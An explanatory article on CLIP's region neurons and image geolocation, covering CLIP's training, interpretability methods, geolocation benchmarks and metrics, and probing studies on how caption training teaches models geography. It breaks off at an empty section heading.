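# Region neurons in CLIP and the location of photos from their content

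## What is CLIP, and what does it mean to locate a photo from its content?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks, released by OpenAI in 2021, that score how well a written description fits an image. CLIP does not generate text and was not designed as a geography model, but it can often place a photo in the right country and sometimes in the right city. Researchers have since found region neurons in CLIP, which are single units that respond mainly to one part of the world. Engineers have also built systems on CLIP that estimate where a photo was taken, a task called image geolocation.

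### How CLIP learns

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding, and one can think of it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions (768 in the version geolocation researchers use most). Training adjusts both encoders until the arrows for a photo and its caption point in nearly the same direction.

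Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. Multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

sim(image, text) = (image · text) / (‖image‖ × ‖text‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1. If embeddings had only two numbers, an image at (3, 4) and a caption at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a caption at (−4, 3) would score 0 with the same image.

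To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from public web sources (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and English Wikipedia article titles, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. Each training step compares every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, producing about a billion similarity scores, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. For each image, the procedure converts the scores of all the captions into probabilities and penalizes the model more when the right caption has a lower probability. It does the same for each caption over all the images, then averages the two penalties. This contrastive objective trains the model to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched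 ones.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to produce each caption word by word. It learned to recognize the object categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photos, three times more slowly than a much simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Training a model to match images with captions, instead of predicting the words, made learning another four times more efficient.

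A trained CLIP model can sort photos into categories that the user chooses. The user writes each category as a sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the photo's. This is called zero-shot prediction because the model needs no training examples for the task. The model can serve as a rough geolocation system if the categories are country names.

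Radford and colleagues trained two kinds of image encoder, five ResNets and three vision transformers. A ResNet passes small filters over the image in a series of layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra token for the whole image. In every layer, attention moves information between the tokens, and then a block called an MLP processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to a running representation, and the final state of the extra token becomes the image's embedding. The transformers reached the same quality as the ResNets with about a third of the computation.

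The distinction matters because researchers studied different models. OpenAI looked for interpretable neurons in a ResNet called RN50x4. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) analyzes vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation with different training data. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a photo locator built on OpenAI's largest vision transformer, ViT-L/14. A neuron in one of these networks may not have a counterpart in another, so a finding about RN50x4 can at most suggest what happens inside PIGEON.

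### Tools for looking inside a network

Suppose someone gives CLIP a photo of a street in Kyoto with a shop sign in Japanese. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

A neuron is one of the numbers the network computes between the pixels and the embedding, and its value for a given input is its activation. One neuron might have an activation of 8 on the Kyoto photo and close to 0 on a photo of a cow. If the Japanese flag and the written word "Japan" also give high values, the neuron probably responds to Japan rather than to shop signs. OpenAI found a real neuron of this sort that responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Its researchers collected the images that activated a neuron most (dataset examples) and adjusted an artificial image step by step to maximize the neuron's activation (feature visualization).

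An attention head is a component of a transformer that gathers information from some tokens and adds it to the running representation. For the Kyoto photo, one head might take most of its information from the patches that show the sign. ViT-L/14 has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers.

A linear probe is a weighted sum that estimates a property from many activations. A researcher takes thousands of photos with known latitudes, fits one weight per activation, and tests the probe on new photos. If it gives about 35 degrees north for the Kyoto street, the activations contain information about latitude. Radford and colleagues preferred probes to retraining the whole network because a probe is too inflexible to make up for what the network failed to learn. But a probe can succeed on information that the network itself never uses.

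A sparse autoencoder addresses a different problem, that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. It is a small network that represents the activations using only a few features from a very large set, and it must be able to reconstruct the original values from those few. The Kyoto photo might activate 30 of 10,000 features, including one for Japanese writing and one for overhead cables.

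Ablation tests whether a component contributes to a model's output. The researcher switches the component off, or replaces its value with its average over many images, and measures how the output changes. If CLIP no longer gives "a photo taken in Japan" the highest score once the supposed Japan neuron is set to its average, the neuron was contributing to that answer. If nothing changes, the network can produce the answer without it. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks in a ViT-L/14 with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the last four attention layers reduced accuracy drastically. The test doesn't measure what the MLP blocks contribute indirectly, through later layers.

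### Measuring how good a guess is

A geolocation system receives a photo without GPS data or other metadata and returns a latitude and longitude. Its error is the great-circle distance between that point and the true one, meaning the shortest route along the Earth's surface. The haversine formula gives it:

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km.

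Researchers most often summarize a system's errors across thousands of photos as accuracy within a distance, the share of photos that the system places within a set radius of the true spot. *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era* (Vo, Jacobs and Hays, 2017) uses five radii from earlier work that are still standard: 1 km (street level), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). The names are loose, since a guess of Brussels for a photo of Prague is roughly 700 km off and still counts as correct at country level.

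The median error is the middle value when one sorts the errors by size, and the mean is their ordinary average. They can rank systems in opposite orders, as two invented systems show on the same five photos:

| | Errors (km) | Median | Mean | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.4, 12, 60, 180, 9,000 | 60 km | 1,850 km | 80% | 80% |
| System B | 300, 400, 500, 600, 700 | 500 km | 500 km | 0% | 100% |

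System A usually guesses close to the true location, but one of its guesses was on the wrong side of the planet. System B always misses by a moderate distance. An investigator looking for a street would want A, while anyone who only needs the general region might prefer B.

Some papers also report a GeoScore, modeled on GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Street View scenes. The score is 5,000 × exp(−d/1492.7), where d is the error in kilometers, so a perfect guess earns 5,000 points and a guess 1,493 km off earns about 1,839. No guess can lose more than 5,000 points, however large its error. On the five photos above, A averages about 3,840 points and B about 3,590.

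The ranking of real systems can also depend on the measure used. *OpenStreetView-5M* (Astruc, Dufour and colleagues, 2024) compared different prediction methods attached to the same CLIP encoder. Predicting coordinates directly gave an average error of 2,992 km, while choosing among some 70,000 cities gave 3,217 km. But choosing a city put 52.2% of photos in the right country, against 35.7% for direct coordinates, and earned a higher GeoScore, 2,600 against 2,052.

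### Locating photos before CLIP

Most early work covered only single cities or famous landmarks. *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) was the first serious attempt to locate photos anywhere on Earth. It compared a new photo with more than six million geotagged Flickr photos and took the location of the closest match. The comparison used overall properties such as color and texture, without identifying what the photo showed. The system placed 16% of a little over 200 test photos within 200 km of their true location, which Carnegie Mellon University described at the time as up to 30 times better than chance. According to Vo and colleagues, about half of the successes were matches to the same spot, and the rest relied on a general similarity in landscape or architecture.

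Google's *PlaNet* treated locating a photo as choosing among areas of the map. Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) divided the Earth into cells and kept splitting any cell that held more than 10,000 of their photos. They discarded cells with fewer than 50, which removed most of the oceans and the poles. This left 26,263 cells (later papers call them geocells), small in cities and large in the countryside. They then used a collection of 126 million web photos to train a neural network to estimate the probability that a photo was taken in each cell.

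PlaNet uses cells because a photo's location can be ambiguous. A fjord may be in Norway or New Zealand, and PlaNet can assign some probability to each, while a network that outputs one pair of coordinates cannot represent both possibilities. Cells also make the answer less precise, because PlaNet returns the center of a cell even when it has recognized the exact building.

Weyand and colleagues compared PlaNet with IM2GPS, and with an improved version that Hays and Efros published in 2014, on the 237 photos of the original IM2GPS test:

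| | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS (2008) | – | 12.0% | 15.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% |
| IM2GPS (2014) | 2.5% | 21.9% | 32.1% | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| PlaNet (2016) | 8.4% | 24.5% | 37.6% | 53.6% | 71.3% |

They read the 2008 figures off a plot, which probably explains the small difference from the university's 16%. PlaNet had 14 times as much data, so the comparison is not purely between methods. On ordinary city scenes, the median error fell from 3,375 km with the 2014 system to 213 km, but on landmark buildings it rose from 61 to 75 km, because matching works very well when someone has already photographed the same building.

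In a small experiment, PlaNet also played 50 rounds of GeoGuessr against ten well-traveled people, who could not turn the camera or zoom in. It narrowly won, with 28 rounds. Its median error was 1,132 km, compared with 2,321 km for the humans, and neither side reached city-level accuracy in any round.

A year later Vo and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a network to choose among map cells, then discarded its predictions and used its internal activations to find similar photos. This method placed 47.7% of the same 237 photos within 200 km of their true locations. They also noticed that smaller cells improved accuracy at street level but, past a certain point, reduced it at the level of countries and continents.

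### The standard test photos

Vo and colleagues introduced two larger test sets, and *GeoCloak* (2026), a study of location privacy, describes both as still widely used. IM2GPS3k holds about 3,000 photos from the Flickr collection behind IM2GPS. YFCC4k is harder, and holds a little over 4,000 random photos from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr items assembled for general computer vision. Both contain what people upload to Flickr, including tourist sights but also food, pets and friends indoors. Astruc and colleagues looked through IM2GPS3k and judged that 35% of its photos give no usable hint of their location. A system that scores well on those photos has presumably learned where Flickr users tend to be.

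Street-level datasets contain outdoor images from cars and dashboards, and nearly all of them include some clue to the location. GWS15k has 15,000 Google Street View images spread fairly evenly over the world, but the original selection is not public. *Towards Interactive Global Geolocation Assistant* (2024) therefore uses a reconstruction and warns against comparing its scores directly with earlier ones. OpenStreetView-5M is public and has 210,122 test images from Mapillary, a crowd-sourced street photo service. Its makers kept every training image at least 1 km away from every test image. They also put each driver's continuous run of images entirely in either the training set or the test set, because the vehicle can reveal the location. For example, GeoGuessr players recognize Ghana by a piece of tape on the roof rack of Google's car.

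The Flickr sets have no such separation. *Pinpoint* (2026) found that a system's reference collection contained a photo from within 1 km of the test photo for 86% of test photos in IM2GPS3k, 94% in YFCC4k and 0.14% in OpenStreetView-5M. So systems may score high at street level on the Flickr sets in large part because they recall much-photographed places.

Some test photos may be in the training data. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) had to remove IM2GPS3k photos that also appear in YFCC100M before training on that collection, and *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built new test sets partly because large language models may have trained on the old ones. CLIP has the same problem because its 400 million pairs include about 15 million photos from YFCC100M. If YFCC4k's photos were as likely to be selected as any others in YFCC100M, about one in seven of them was among the pairs.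 It is less clear how much this helps CLIP. Radford and colleagues checked a different set of YFCC100M photos, labeled by country, and found that 21.5% overlapped with the training data but the overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2%. The duplicates' captions often did not mention the place.

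## What are region neurons, and what do they respond to?

A region neuron responds to one part of the world in almost any form. A country's name in large letters, a typical building, a local animal and the country's outline on a map can all activate the same neuron.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) first described region neurons, along with neurons for famous people, emotions, religions, brands, holidays and art styles. They took the word "multimodal" from neuroscience, where researchers in 2005 had reported a single human brain cell that responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Older vision models had nothing quite like this. A face neuron in Inception v1, for example, responds to photos of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels,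 so when one of its neurons responds to a written word, the network has in effect learned to read the word from the picture.

Goh and colleagues looked at four CLIP models and concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet. They examined the 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer, just before the network condenses the image into one embedding. Each neuron is a filter that the network applies at every position of a coarse grid over the image, so a flag can activate the same neuron wherever it appears.

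In a random sample of 50 of these neurons, the researchers judged 38 to be interpretable and another nine to respond to several recognizable but unrelated things. They could not interpret the remaining three. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

### How to find out what a neuron responds to

Besides looking at each neuron's top images, the researchers fed pictures of English words to the image encoder and ranked the words by how strongly they activated each neuron. This quickly suggests a label without anyone having to interpret photos. But some neurons in this layer respond to spelling as well as meaning. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Comparing the whole layer's activations on pictures of different words shows the same mixture. The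 words closest to "France" include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", "Les" and "Des".

The artificial images made by feature visualization are less useful for neurons that respond to many kinds of content. They either show several kinds on top of each other or only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the image toward a chosen theme, such as architecture, nature, faces or text. They first collected images of the theme and trained a linear probe to distinguish them from ordinary images, using activations from a lower layer of the network. Then they searched for the image x with the highest value of

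f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

Here g(x) is the lower-layer activations, f is the rest of the computation up to the neuron, and w is the weights of the probe. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and ∇f is how much a small change in each lower-layer activation affects the neuron. The first term is the neuron's own activation. The second term increases with signs of the theme, but only where they affect the neuron.

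Suppose there are only two lower-layer activations, 2 and 3, and the probe gives both a weight of 1. The neuron depends on the first activation with a slope of 0.5 and doesn't depend on the second. The second term is then 1 × 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 × 0 = 1. Without the slopes it would be 5, and 3 of that would come from the activation that doesn't affect the neuron.

This technique can generate an "architecture" image or a "face" image for a region neuron. It pushes the image toward a face whether or not faces strongly activate the neuron, so the result can show what sort of face activates the neuron most, but not how often faces activate it in ordinary photos.

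For region neurons, the researchers ran an additional test in which they showed the network unlabeled world maps and looked at where on the map each neuron responded. A neuron that responds to the shape of Australia, and also to Australian words and photos, is hard to explain as a detector of a texture or color that Australian photos happen to share.

All of these methods favor the strongest responses, which are rare. To see what a neuron does the rest of the time, Goh and colleagues sorted images by activation and labeled them by hand:

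1. They divided the range between a neuron's lowest and highest activation into equal intervals.
2. They drew a fixed number of images for each interval from data that resembled CLIP's training data but had played no part in training. Filling the extreme intervals meant running millions of images through the network.
3. A person looked through the images without knowing their activations, chose a set of categories, and assigned each image to one.
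4. For each interval, the researchers calculated what share of the images belonged to each category.

It matters that the labeler couldn't see the activations, because someone who expects a neuron to respond to Africa might otherwise count borderline images as related to Africa. The network normally sets negative activations to zero, but the researchers recorded the values before that step so they could also see which images make a neuron's activation negative.

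The resulting plots show what kinds of photos produce a given activation, but not what share of a category the neuron responds to. Suppose 500 photos in a collection of a million show the flag of Ghana, and a neuron responds strongly to 20 of them and to nothing else. The top interval would contain only Ghanaian flags, so the neuron would look perfect. The other 480 flags would be hard to notice in the plot because they would be grouped with nearly a million other photos whose activations are close to zero.

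Goh and colleagues plotted only three neurons in this way, one each for Donald Trump, mental illness and a part of Africa. Their claims about the other region neurons rest on top images, words, visualizations and maps. These methods only observe the network. For some emotion neurons, the researchers also raised a neuron's activation on a blank image and checked that the score of the matching emotion word went up, but they reported no such experiment for region neurons. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off certain neurons in some newer models that write text selectively harms answers about particular cultures.

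### What activates a region neuron

Goh and colleagues found that region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, architecture, distinctive clothing and wildlife, and prominent public figures. They also respond to faces of the region's most common ethnicity. CLIP has few neurons devoted specifically to ethnicity, and region neurons mostly represent it instead.

The things a region neuron responds to can be only loosely connected. The Northern Hemisphere neuron, for example, responds to bears, moose, coniferous forest and the entire northern third of a world map. A moose and the coast of Siberia share a topic but no visual feature, and the researchers compare such neurons to the topics that language models derive from words that tend to occur together.

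On maps, region neurons respond most strongly around coastlines with an unusual shape. For Australia, these are the Gulf of Carpentaria and the Cape York Peninsula, the deep notch and the spike on the northern coast. For Africa, it is the Gulf of Guinea, where the western bulge meets the rest of the continent. The network seems to identify regions on a map by a few memorable outlines, much as a person would, and a country may produce a weaker response just because its border is plain.

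Writing can give CLIP clues to a photo's location through the meaning of the words or through the script. CLIP can often link a word in the Latin alphabet to its meaning, sometimes even in languages other than English. For example, a neuron for positive feelings responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". Arabic, Chinese or Japanese script activates the neuron for the matching region, but Goh and colleagues could not find any case in which the model linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. In the imagined Kyoto photo, the shop sign would count as evidence for Japan because the characters are Japanese. If the sign included the city's name in those characters, the name would probably add nothing more, while "Kyoto" in Latin letters might help a good deal.

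### From hemispheres to coastlines

Region neurons vary widely in the area they cover. Some respond to the whole world or the Northern Hemisphere, others to continents or countries, and others to smaller areas such as the US West Coast, Israel and Palestine, or New York.

These neurons form a rough hierarchy, but a neuron for a large region does not always respond to the smaller regions inside it. The Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities. But when something points specifically to the West Coast, generally only the West Coast neuron responds, and the United States neuron does not. The United States neuron behaves more like a neuron for the country in general than one for everything in it.

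Identifying a photo's country from CLIP's neurons therefore requires checking the neurons for regions within the country as well as the neuron for the country itself. A picture of an American flag might activate the United States neuron, while a picture of a Los Angeles street might leave it near zero even though the network has plenty of evidence that the street is American. CLIP also doesn't have a neuron for every place it can identify. OpenAI researchers noticed that the model often recognized San Francisco in their own photos, sometimes down to the neighborhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron.

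CLIP models also differ in which regions get a neuron, and the differences seem to be partly due to chance. Every model that Goh and colleagues examined has an Australia neuron, but not every model has one for the United Kingdom. This is surprising if the number of training images determines which regions get a neuron, since the English-language web presumably contains at least as much about Britain as about Australia.

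The researchers suggest that this is because some places fit easily into a larger group. In models without a UK neuron, the Europe neuron seems to cover British content. Australia is both a country and a continent, so there is no obvious larger region to include it in and no obvious way to split it up. Some models have a single neuron for Africa, while others have separate ones, for example for South and West Africa and for East Africa. The researchers present this explanation as an intuition. Four models of different sizes are not enough to test it, since that would require training many CLIP models that differ only in their random starting point.

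A second research group, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), also found region neurons. *DORA* studied RN50, a smaller CLIP model with 2,048 neurons in the corresponding layer. The researchers generated three artificial images for each neuron, compared how neurons responded to such images, and placed those with similar responses close together on a chart. Neurons for India, China and Japan lay near one another, and the researchers listed 14 that they considered geographic and Asian. The grouping was based on activations, with no information about which countries are neighbors, but people assigned the labels by looking at each neuron's artificial images and the photos that activated it most. Much of this material came from Microscope, OpenAI's public catalog of neurons, so the study confirms the finding with different researchers but largely the same tools.

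### How many region neurons are there?

Goh and colleagues estimated the number of region neurons from the words that activate each neuron most. They made a list of geographic words, consisting of the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the matching adjectives and names for inhabitants, and currencies. Then they counted how many of each neuron's top five words were on the list.

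In RN50x4, all five words were geographic for 64 of the 2,560 neurons (2.5%). In the other CLIP models, the share was between 2% and 4%.

This rule is strict, and it misses neurons whose words only imply a place. "Hockey" is a top word for a Canada neuron, "volkswagen" for a German one and "palm" for one that responds to the equatorial regions, and none of the three would be on a list of place names. To correct for this, the researchers grouped the neurons by how many of their five words were geographic, estimated what fraction of each group was really regional, and added up the results:

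number of region neurons ≈ N₀p₀ + N₁p₁ + … + N₅p₅

where N₃, for instance, is the number of neurons with three geographic words and p₃ is the fraction of those that a person would call regional. The total depends on how one draws the line:

| Definition | Share of neurons | Number in RN50x4 |
|---|---|---|
| All five top words are geographic | 2.5% | 64 |
| Regional, on a fairly conservative definition | about 4% | about 100 |
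| Regional, on a liberal definition | up to 8% | up to about 205 |

If all 64 neurons from the first row are truly regional, the conservative estimate adds nearly 40 whose top words are at least partly non-geographic, and the liberal one adds about 140. The difference between 4% and 8% depends mostly on whether one counts neurons that respond to both a region and something unrelated, and neurons for a subject linked to geography, such as cold weather. Goh and colleagues describe the distinction between regional and non-regional as blurry for many neurons.

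Even the generous count starts from English words, so it could miss a neuron that responds to a region's buildings or landscapes but to few English words connected with the region. It could also include too many neurons. The Philadelphia and Philippines neuron might well have several place names among its top words, but at least some of them seem to be there because of their spelling. World maps would not give a better count, because neurons for small areas such as New York may not respond to a map of the whole globe.

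Any such count also assumes that the neuron is the right unit to count, which is doubtful. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) found in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* that one neuron in a larger CLIP ResNet can affect the embedding in several distinct ways, depending on which attention head passes its signal on.

### The Africa neurons

RN50x4 has three neurons that respond to different parts of Africa. To see which parts, the researchers fed the network pictures of country names and colored each country on a map by how strongly its name activated each neuron. The three maps highlighted different areas.

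Goh and colleagues were struck that a model trained on English-language data divides Africa into regions instead of treating it as one place. But they estimate that its three neurons make up only about 4% of the region neurons, while Africa has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its population. (The exact share depends on the count above, since three neurons are 4.7% of 64 and about 3% of 100.) By contrast, several Western countries have a neuron of their own, and some have neurons for regions within them.

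CLIP may still be able to distinguish Kenya from Tanzania, because a network can represent many more things with combinations of neurons than with single ones. The number of neurons for a place is therefore at best a rough sign of how much detail CLIP has about it.

Some of that detail was new to the researchers. One of the first artificial images they made to visualize the South African neuron contained the text "Imbewu". They looked it up and found that it was a South African television drama.

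They applied the labeling procedure described above to one of the three, which they call the East Africa neuron, and sorted more than 400 images by hand. At high activations, the images mostly showed flags, country names and other strong national associations, including maps, television networks, mobile phone companies and the endings of national web addresses. At medium activations, most of the images seemed to have activated the neuron because of the ethnicity of the people in them. Of the three neurons they plotted, this was the first in which they saw such a clear change between medium and strong activations.

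Their tentative explanation is that almost any photo of people contains some information about ethnicity, but this is weak evidence of where the photo was taken, while flags are rare but very informative. To illustrate with invented numbers, if people of African descent appear in 40% of photos from Ghana and 4% of photos from elsewhere, seeing them makes Ghana ten times more likely relative to other places. If the Ghanaian flag appears in one in a thousand photos from Ghana and one in a million from elsewhere, seeing it makes Ghana a thousand times more likely relative to other places.

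The medium range matters more for ordinary photos because, as Goh and colleagues note, high activations become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. If the number of images halved with each one-unit increase in activation, for example, an activation of 5 would be 32 times as common as an activation of 10. Most of the time this neuron responds to what people look like, though someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that it responds to flags and country names. A photo of a Ghanaian family in London could presumably activate it too, but the published plots do not test such cases.

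The images that lowered the activation included people of non-African descent and symbols of other countries, such as the British flag and the logo of the carmaker Tesla. Images of military vehicles and handguns produced many of the most negative values. The researchers guess that Ghana scores better than most African countries on an index of peacefulness, and that the network may have learned the contrast. The experiment does not test this, and other explanations are easy to think of.

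The descriptions of this neuron are also inconsistent. The main text calls it the East Africa neuron, but according to the plot's caption, the word that activates it most strongly is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. Perhaps the label is a mistake, or perhaps the neuron covers a wider area than its name suggests. The caption also lists people of African descent alongside country names among the things that activate the neuron most, while the main text places ethnicity in the medium range. The change between the two ranges is probably real, since it comes from the blind labeling. But it is safer to think of this as a neuron for some part of Africa than for East Africa in particular.

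Goh and colleagues also looked at the activations of the other two Africa neurons. They suspected interesting differences beyond names and flags, but wrote that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate them. The same problem must affect other region neurons, since the labeler's familiarity with a place limits how specific the label can be.

### Neurons that are only partly regional

Many other neurons respond mainly to something other than a place but also respond weakly to part of a world map. Goh and colleagues call them "secondarily regional". A neuron for entrepreneurship responds to California, and a neuron for cold responds to the Arctic. A neuron for angels responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map, apparently because the city's name contains the word "angel".

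Some of these links are stereotypes. For example, an immigration neuron responds to Latin America, and a terrorism neuron responds to the Middle East.

Whether a neuron counts as a region neuron can depend on who describes it. OpenAI's summary of the research mentions a "Middle East" neuron, number 1895, that is associated with terrorism. This appears to be the same neuron that the paper describes as a terrorism neuron with a regional side. The choice depends on whether the region or terrorism is considered its main subject, and its top images and words may not show which it is.

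Weak map responses can also lead to false discoveries. With 2,560 neurons and a map full of lines, colors and shapes, some neurons will respond a little to part of the map for reasons unrelated to geography. For example, a neuron that responds to a certain shade of blue could seem to favor whichever ocean the mapmaker printed in that shade. Goh and colleagues therefore recommend checking that such a neuron responds to the same region on several maps, and to the written names of countries or cities there, before calling it regional.

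## Why does learning from captions teach a model geography?

Radford and colleagues noticed during development that CLIP could recognize many places. One explanation is that captions often depend on where a photo was taken, so an image encoder that must match photos with captions has to extract information about the place. If so, models that learn from images alone should encode less geographic information.

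### The argument from captions

As an invented example, suppose a training batch of 32,768 captioned photos includes eight of hotels, each with a caption naming a different city. An encoder that recognizes hotels but not cities can rule out the other 32,760 captions, but the best it can do is give each hotel caption a probability of 1/8. CLIP's penalty is the negative logarithm of the right caption's probability, here −ln(1/8), or about 2.1. If the encoder also responds to the tiled walls in the Lisbon photo, and this raises the right caption's probability to 1/2, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Training therefore strengthens the encoder's response to visual cues that distinguish Lisbon from the other seven cities.

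A caption can depend on a place without naming it. Goh and colleagues note that people are more likely to discuss blizzards in Canada and Vegemite in Australia. They expect a text encoder to learn such topics, as language models generally do. For the two encoders' outputs to match, either the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts of these topics or the text encoder has to lose them. Goh and colleagues proposed this explanation after finding the region neurons, so the neurons are not an independent test of it.

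The argument depends on place names being common in captions, and they are. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find locations in English captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses, beaches and flags, from three large web datasets. Between 42% and 45% of the captions contained a clue to the country, but the share varied greatly by subject. In one dataset, it was 83% for hotels, 80% for flags, 33% for cars and 17% for kitchens. OpenAI has not published the captions used to train CLIP, so the figures for CLIP may differ.

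The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions with a location, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. This is consistent with CLIP's region neurons being more detailed for the West. Some CLIP models have no UK neuron, but a lack of data is a less likely explanation because the UK was among the two most frequent countries in all three datasets.

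A caption can name a place other than the one where the photo was taken. For example, the caption "flag of Ghana" names Ghana even if the flag hangs in London. Captions should therefore teach a model what people associate with a place, which only partly matches what is visible there.

### Reading coordinates from a model's activations

*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci et al., 2026) compares eight image-only models with ten trained on images and text. Among the image-only models, ViT-MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture, while DINOv2 learns to produce matching outputs for altered versions of the same picture. The plain ViT learns to sort photos into labeled categories, so it learns from human labels but not from captions. The text-trained group includes CLIP, its open reproduction MetaCLIP, and several VLMs,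 which connect an image encoder to a language model.

The test photos came from four million Flickr images in the YFCC100M dataset. The researchers grouped them by appearance into 40 clusters, such as streets, food, musicians and signs, and added a separate set of landmarks. Because most of the photos came from Europe and North America, they divided the world into areas and took at most five photos per area, up to 5,000 for each cluster and for the landmarks. This only partly corrected the imbalance. The G7 countries' share of the Flickr photos fell from 57% to 44%, and Africa's rose from 1.6% to 3.7%.

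For every layer of every model, they fitted a linear probe that estimates latitude and longitude from the activations. They used ridge regression, which looks for the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the activations, with one row per photo, and Y holds the true coordinates. The first term is the total squared error. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training photos. λ sets the strength of that penalty.

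They scored each probe on photos left out of the fitting, using R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For latitude, y is a photo's true value, ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average true value over the photos. Suppose four photos come from latitudes 0, 20, 40 and 60. Always guessing the average, 30, gives a total squared error of 900 + 100 + 100 + 900 = 2,000 and an R² of 0. A probe that misses each photo by 10 degrees has a total squared error of 400, so its R² is 1 − 400/2,000 = 0.8. Perfect estimates give an R² of 1, and a probe that does worse than always guessing the average has a negative R².

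An R² of 0.8 can still allow errors of 10 degrees of latitude, or about 1,100 km. On the real landmark photos, the probe for CLIP-large had an R² of 0.72 and a median error of 1,092 km. The median was 828 km for photos from Europe and more than 8,000 km for those from South America. These probes measure whether a model separates broad parts of the world, and provide little evidence of whether it could identify the street where a photo was taken.

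### What the probes found

The table gives the R² of seven of the models, averaged over all the image groups and for four of them:

| Model | Text in training | Average | Streets | Landmarks | Text | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (a VLM) | yes | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| CLIP-large | yes | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Web-SSL DINO-7B | no | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
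| CLIP-base | yes | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2-giant | no | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ViT-large | no | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| ViT-MAE-large | no | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Most of the larger text-trained models averaged above 0.4. All the image-only models averaged below 0.3 except Web-SSL DINO-7B, which has seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). No model did well on close-ups of objects, where the best score was 0.18.

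Locatelli and colleagues stress that CLIP-base beats the much larger DINOv2-giant on average, but the lead is small and reverses on streets and buildings. CLIP-base does better on subjects such as food, children and written text. The pattern is clearer with CLIP-large, which leads DINOv2-giant by 0.17 on streets but by 0.35 on sports and 0.36 on large gatherings. Buildings look different from region to region whether or not anyone describes them. A photo of a football match may show little of its surroundings, but its caption often names the teams or the event, so one would expect captions to help most with such photos.

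Captions should also help with written text. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) trained CLIP models on different selections of web data and found that the models learn to read from "parrot captions", which repeat words visible in the picture. If a photo and its caption both contain the word "Lisbon", the model can learn the link between them directly. Locatelli and colleagues write that image-only models lack the text-trained models' ability to locate photos of text and signs. Their full results support this better for text than for signs, where the image-only Web-SSL DINO-7B reached 0.57 and CLIP-large reached 0.69.

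Image-only models might also contain the same information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. To check, the researchers repeated the test with small neural networks as probes, which can detect more complicated patterns. No model's score rose significantly, so the type of probe probably does not explain the gap.

### The same pictures, with and without captions

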